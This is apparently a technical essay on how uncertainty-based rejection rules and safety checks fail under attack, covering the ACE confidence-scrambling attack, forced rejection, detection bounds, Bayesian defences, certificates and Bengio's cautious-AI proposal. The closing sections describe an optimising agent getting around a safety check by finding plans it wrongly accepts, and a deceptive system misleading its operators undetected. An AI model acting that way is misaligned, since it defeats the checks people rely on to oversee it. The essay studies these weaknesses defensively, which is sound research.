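Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the rule flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are unfamiliar.

The rule is still useful here, because only 5 of the 94,910 accepted inputs, about 1 in 19,000, are unfamiliar. But a reviewer has to check more than 50 flags for each unfamiliar input found, and may well stop looking carefully after so many false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, a rule that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of familiar ones.

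A catch rate of 95% is also optimistic. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* reports how well predictive entropy separates CIFAR-10 photographs from ten classes of CIFAR-100 for six adversarially trained networks. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks missed between 51% and 70% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, even though they were unaltered. If the rule in the example caught only 40%, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

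An attacker chooses how many hostile inputs to send and what they look like, so error rates measured on ordinary inputs are a poor guide to how well a rejection rule will perform against an attack.

### Scrambling the order of the scores

For a given coverage, the rule depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. An attacker can therefore ruin it without changing a single prediction, by making the network less confident where it is right and more confident where it is wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, works as follows:

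1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the pixels, and take the sign.
2. If the prediction is correct, step against the gradient to lower the confidence. If it is wrong, step along the gradient to raise it.
3. If the step changes the predicted class, halve it and try again, up to 15 times.

The third step leaves accuracy unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. The changes to the image can also be much smaller than in ordinary attacks, because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary.

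The table shows results on ImageNet for an attacker who has no access to the target network and computes gradients on substitute networks. The figures are selective risks in per cent, averaged over all possible coverages. Rejecting at random would give the overall error rate in the second column, so a figure above that rate means the rule is worse than random.

| Model | Overall error | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
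|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, other types as substitutes | 22.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s, ResNet50s as substitutes | 22.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 38.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
| MobileNetV2 with Monte Carlo dropout | 28.2 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 21.3 | 27.5 |

A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than 1/255, which is an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At this budget, the attack with full access to the single ResNet50 raised the average selective risk to 55.5%. The worst possible order, with every error ranked above every correct answer, would give about 58%. For EfficientNet, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

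The ensemble and the dropout network resisted attack somewhat better than single ordinary networks, and larger ensembles did better than small ones. But at the largest budget, the dropout network's scores were hardly better than random. In tests with full access, larger attacks on dropout worked better when the attacker switched dropout off and targeted the plain network's confidence than when the attacker targeted the predictive entropy directly. Evidently, the attacker did not have to account for the weight samples to defeat a network that averages over them.

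ACE's one serious requirement is that the attacker must know whether each prediction is correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. They also point out that some attackers don't care whether the predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower its confidence in every refusal.

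### Forced rejection

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) divides attacks on uncertainty by the damage they do. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty score so that the system accepts inputs it should have rejected. An underconfidence attack raises the score so that the system rejects good inputs or sends them all to a person. The system then makes no wrong decisions but is of little use. The paper's example is a doctor who has to recheck tumour outlines because an attacker has raised the software's uncertainty about them.

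If the reviewers are already busy, an attacker can overload them without altering many inputs. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and flags 5% of them, while its reviewers can handle 600. If an attacker pushes another 200 inputs over the threshold, the system flags 700 a day and the backlog grows by 100 a day. The obvious way to clear the backlog is to raise the threshold, but the system then accepts more of the inputs the rule was meant to stop, which can make a later overconfidence attack easier.

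Forcing the rule to reject an input is also likely to be easy. Arce and colleagues raised a small BNN's entropy on MNIST digits by changing the digits very slightly. The geometry of the two spheres also means that most points are close to a rejected one, even if the rule rejects only 1% of points.

Ledda and colleagues tested only the overconfidence attack. On CIFAR-10, they compared an attack that minimises the variance across sampled networks with one that pushes the averaged prediction towards the class it already favours. The second attack worked better for dropout, although it doesn't target the variance directly, and it left the accuracy unchanged. In a mixture of 600 familiar photographs from CIFAR-10 and 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, the attack on the unfamiliar photographs eventually made the rule reject the familiar ones first.

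In the experiments, ensembles of five networks were the easiest of the methods to manipulate. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the variance across an ensemble fell to about $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. This is consistent with the ACE results, which show that an ensemble resists attacks better than one ordinary network. But the best method on benchmarks without attacks is not necessarily the best choice for a rejection rule that somebody may attack.

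### Why strong detection claims are suspect

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Many researchers have hoped for an advantage because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

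Call a detector robust on an image $x$ at budget $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance $\epsilon$. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat x$, the classifier does the following:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts, the classifier returns the detector's label.
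2. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the clean image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. Within this distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly, and it accepted this one, so the label is correct.

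The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search over all nearby images would take far too long, but it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers.

The proof therefore gives a quick way to test any detection claim, which is to ask whether a classifier could plausibly reach the claimed accuracy at half the budget. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far beyond the best known. For example, one detector for CIFAR-10 claimed a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget. Another paper reported success on MNIST at a budget larger than the average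 distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. Within such a budget, an attacker can often replace the image with a real digit of another class, which no detector could reasonably reject.

The 14 include the dropout-variance detector of Feinman and colleagues, whose claims implied an accuracy of at least 43% where the best classifier had 36%. This excess is smaller than most of the others, but the detector still failed. Ledda and colleagues report that it originally caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms, and that Carlini and Wagner then evaded it 98% of the time, though with a notably large perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, also found that many failed against attackers who did not know which defence they faced.

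Tramèr thinks the detectors probably did well because most of the papers tested them on only a few fixed attacks, none designed against the detector itself. He doesn't claim to have proved any detector wrong. A detector that passed all tests might really imply a breakthrough in classification, though nobody had claimed one.

His definition of success ignores forced rejection, so a detector that rejects every altered image counts as robust. If we also require that an attacker can't force a rejection, the detector must accept and correctly classify every version of the image within $\epsilon$, as a robust classifier does at the full budget. A system that has to keep working under attack therefore gains nothing from a rejection rule on the inputs it should answer.

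The proof doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs either. A shoe has no correct digit label, so there is no accuracy to compare.

### What adversarial training buys

Training on attacked images can make the uncertainty score harder to move, but it also makes the network less confident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* explains this with a two-class problem. Let $z$ be the true probability that an image is a 7, and suppose that an attacker can lower the probability the network gives to the correct class by $\beta$, whichever class that is. The output that minimises the expected loss under attack is

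$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the network should output 0.68. This raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.90 bits, although the image is no more ambiguous.

The experiments agree with the formula. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 14 of 15 adversarially trained networks were right 9 to 39 percentage points more often than their confidence implied. The most underconfident network classified 86% of images correctly with an average confidence of about 47%. With an average that low, a rule that requires 90% confidence would reject more than half of all images.

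The paper argues that attackers find it harder to push the entropy below a given value when it starts higher. This is true of a fixed threshold, but an operator would lower the required confidence by raising the entropy threshold to keep the coverage the same. That undoes part of the supposed protection, because the attacker no longer has to push the entropy as low. The protection depends on how far an attacker can move the entropy compared with the gap in entropy between good and bad inputs.

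The paper measures the first of these quantities. For each image, it runs one attack to raise the entropy and another to lower it, and records the difference. On CIFAR-10, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 at a budget of 8/255, excluding one network with unreliable gradients. On ImageNet, it was between 1.35 and 2.27 at a budget of 4/255. The maximum possible differences are 2.30 and 6.91 respectively, if the logarithms are natural, as seems likely. An attacker can evidently still change the score substantially.

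The test with unfamiliar classes shows how this affects a rejection rule. An attack at 8/255 reduced the AUC of five of the six networks from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Detection at that level is poor, but better than in the networks without adversarial training, where Ledda and colleagues saw the order of the scores reversed. The sixth network fell from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance. Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier tested ACE on an adversarially trained network and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. Both results are plausible, because ACE raises some scores and lowers others, so small changes are enough to alter their order.

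None of these networks was Bayesian, and the score was the entropy of a single network's prediction. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* explains that robust networks with a measure of model uncertainty are hard to find because few adversarial training researchers use Bayesian models.

### Training a BNN against a random attacker

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* does apply the idea to BNNs. It treats the attack as random, with a distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over altered images, and trains the network as if each label belonged to an altered image that nobody observed:

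$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where the attack always makes the same change and the network has only one set of weights. The designer can instead mix several kinds of attack, or train a second network to produce the attacks. Predictions take no longer than for an ordinary BNN, because all the extra computation happens in training.

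A second defence, purification, tries to infer the clean image at test time, without changing how the BNN is trained. In the simple version the paper tests, the BNN compares the altered image with every training image and averages its predictions for them, giving more weight to those an attacker could plausibly have started from. This requires the whole training set at test time and a formula for the probability of the attack, and often no such formula exists.

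The tests used variational BNNs on MNIST and limited the change to each image to a Euclidean norm of 2. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.07. The entropy attack takes PGD steps that raise the predictive entropy instead of the loss. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 53 | 89 |
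| One-step adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 60 | 79 |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97 | 70 | 87 | 94 |
| Training on attacks from a second network | 96 | 60 | 83 | 93 |
| Purification, adaptive version | 89 | 81 | 84 | 88 |

Both random-attack defences kept their clean accuracy and made PGD much less effective. The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing, because that baseline was trained only on single-step attacks and did badly even on clean digits. The mixture also included PGD and PGD+, so its results in those two columns are for kinds of attack it had trained on.

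The entropy attack hardly reduced the undefended BNN's accuracy, as expected, because it aims for the decision boundary, not past it. Logarithmic loss is a better measure of forced rejection because it rises when the network becomes less sure of a correct answer. The attack raised this loss from 0.12 to 0.41 for the undefended BNN and from 0.22 to 0.43 for the BNN trained on a mixture of attacks. Under attack, the better-defended network was therefore no surer of the right answers than the undefended one. Purification did worse, with a loss of 3.46 even on clean digits, so its uncertainty is a bad basis for rejecting inputs.

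In regression, the entropy attack does far more damage, and the defence helps more. On the wine data, the attack raised the undefended BNN's error from 0.75 to 15.6. For a BNN trained on attacks from a second network, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.89.

The paper also tests a rejection rule directly. It mixes equal numbers of digits and clothes, then attacks the digits to cause errors and raise their entropy, and the clothes to lower theirs. The rule discards the more uncertain half. At every attack strength, the two random-attack defences gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than purification did. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to real use, but it uses MNIST-sized images and a score that doesn't separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

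### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate doesn't depend on anyone finding the best attack, but certified methods can guarantee the outcome for relatively few images. Tramèr compares the best certified results at the time for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10:

| Guarantee | Budget | Images covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4/255 | 39% |
| Correct answer or rejection | 8/255 | 37% |
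| Correct answer | 8/255 | 33% |
| Correct answer or rejection | 16/255 | 32% |

The option to reject roughly doubles the budget, as his theorem predicts. One can also turn a certified classifier into a detector by rejecting every image whose certificate fails at half the budget, but its accuracy on clean images then falls to its certified accuracy. A detector built from the classifier in the first row would correctly classify only 39% of ordinary photographs, and it would reject most of the others even without an attack.

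A certificate for a BNN has to account for variation in the weights as well as the pixels. The simplest case is a fixed set of sampled networks, where one can certify each network separately and combine the results. Suppose there are two classes, and for every permitted change to an image, each of five networks provably gives "7" a probability between 90% and 99%. The averaged prediction must then stay in the same range, so its entropy is at most 0.47 bits and the mutual information is at most about 0.03 bits. No permitted change can make a rule with thresholds above these values reject the image.

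Preventing the opposite attack requires a proof that the networks keep disagreeing. Suppose that for every permitted change to a picture of a shoe, three of the five networks give "7" a probability of at least 90% and the other two give it at most 10%. The mutual information then never falls below 0.51 bits, so a rule with a threshold below that always rejects the shoe. No such proof is possible if the networks agree about the unchanged picture.

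If a BNN draws new weights for every prediction, a guarantee about a particular set of networks is not enough. If 100 randomly sampled networks were all certified to give "7" a probability of at least 90%, we could be 95% confident that at least 97% of the posterior does the same. The remaining 3% could output anything, so the average probability for "7" could fall to about 87%. This bound is still useful, but it covers only the approximate posterior that produced the samples, not networks that the approximation leaves out. The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that ranges as narrow as 90% to 99% could be certified for only a minority of photographs.

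### Stopping or asking as a safety measure

In AI safety, the input to such a rule is often an action that a system is considering, and rejection means that the system stops or asks a person. Researchers hope that a system that can detect its own uncertainty will not act confidently on a wrong guess about what people want. Reward learning is a natural place to try this, because a system that keeps many plausible reward functions can ask a person when they disagree. ReQueST does this with hypothetical behaviour that it generates.

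Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, wants to use the posterior in a more cautious way. His system would keep a distribution over hypotheses $H$ about how the world works, given all its data $\mathcal D$. It would refuse an action $a$ in a context $c$ if it found any hypothesis for which

$$P(H, \text{harm} \mid a, c, \mathcal{D}) > \text{threshold}$$

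The system refuses an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause serious harm. The reasoning is that the correct hypothesis must be among the plausible ones, so the system will refuse any action that the correct hypothesis predicts would cause serious harm. The actions it allows should therefore be safe.

Bengio's rule differs from a threshold on mutual information. If all hypotheses agree that an action would kill people, mutual information is zero, but the rule still rejects the action. The rule also doesn't stop the system when the hypotheses disagree only about something harmless. These are clear advantages for a safety check.

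A threshold can miss harmful actions when many hypotheses share the posterior, because the formula multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of harm under it. If 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses all predict harm with certainty, each product is only 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 would let the action through. To prevent this, one would have to group similar hypotheses or also check their combined probability of harm.

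Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so Bengio proposes training a large neural network to approximate it. He distinguishes three kinds of error. The probabilities may be slightly off, which more training can correct. The network may treat a false hypothesis as plausible, which he considers not too worrying because it only makes the system more cautious than necessary. The network may also miss a plausible hypothesis altogether, which he considers the serious danger because the system could then be confidently wrong about harm.

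Missing hypotheses are hard to notice because samples from the network almost never include hypotheses to which it assigns low probability. Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates have gaps for the same reason. Bengio proposes searching deliberately for overlooked hypotheses and having the system consider every theory that people have written down. If this worked, the system would miss only hypotheses that humans have also missed. But a list of written theories seems more useful for science than for the many small assumptions behind an everyday decision.

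His relaxed view of false hypotheses also seems doubtful given that attackers can force rejections. If a system refuses whenever one hypothesis predicts disaster, an attacker can easily trigger a refusal by making just one such hypothesis plausible. Even without an attacker, if the system wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions and harmful ones are rare, nearly all its refusals are mistakes, and its owners will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the check off.

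An agent that looks for the most profitable plan among those the rule accepts is also, in effect, searching for plans that the rule wrongly accepts, whether or not anybody intended it to. It can try a great many plans, and it needs only one such mistake to get around the rule. Bengio would reduce this risk by continuing to train the network or by sampling more hypotheses while the system runs. Ideally, he would have a mathematical proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. Such a proof would be a certificate in the sense used above, but for a system vastly larger than the CIFAR-10 networks for which about a third of images can now be certified.

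Two broader problems may keep Bayesian methods from contributing much to AI safety. The methods have tended to lag years behind the strongest models, largely because they take so much more computation. A future system may also consist of many parts, and making each part Bayesian does not make the whole system behave like a cautious Bayesian reasoner. Still, today's methods may reach their limits, and it would then be good to have an alternative ready. This possibility justifies some research, but it is speculation about how the field will develop.

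Even an accurate measure of uncertainty would not detect deception. A system that intends to mislead its operators may have no uncertainty about what they want or what its plan will do, so a rule that rejects plans only when uncertainty is high would let this one through.
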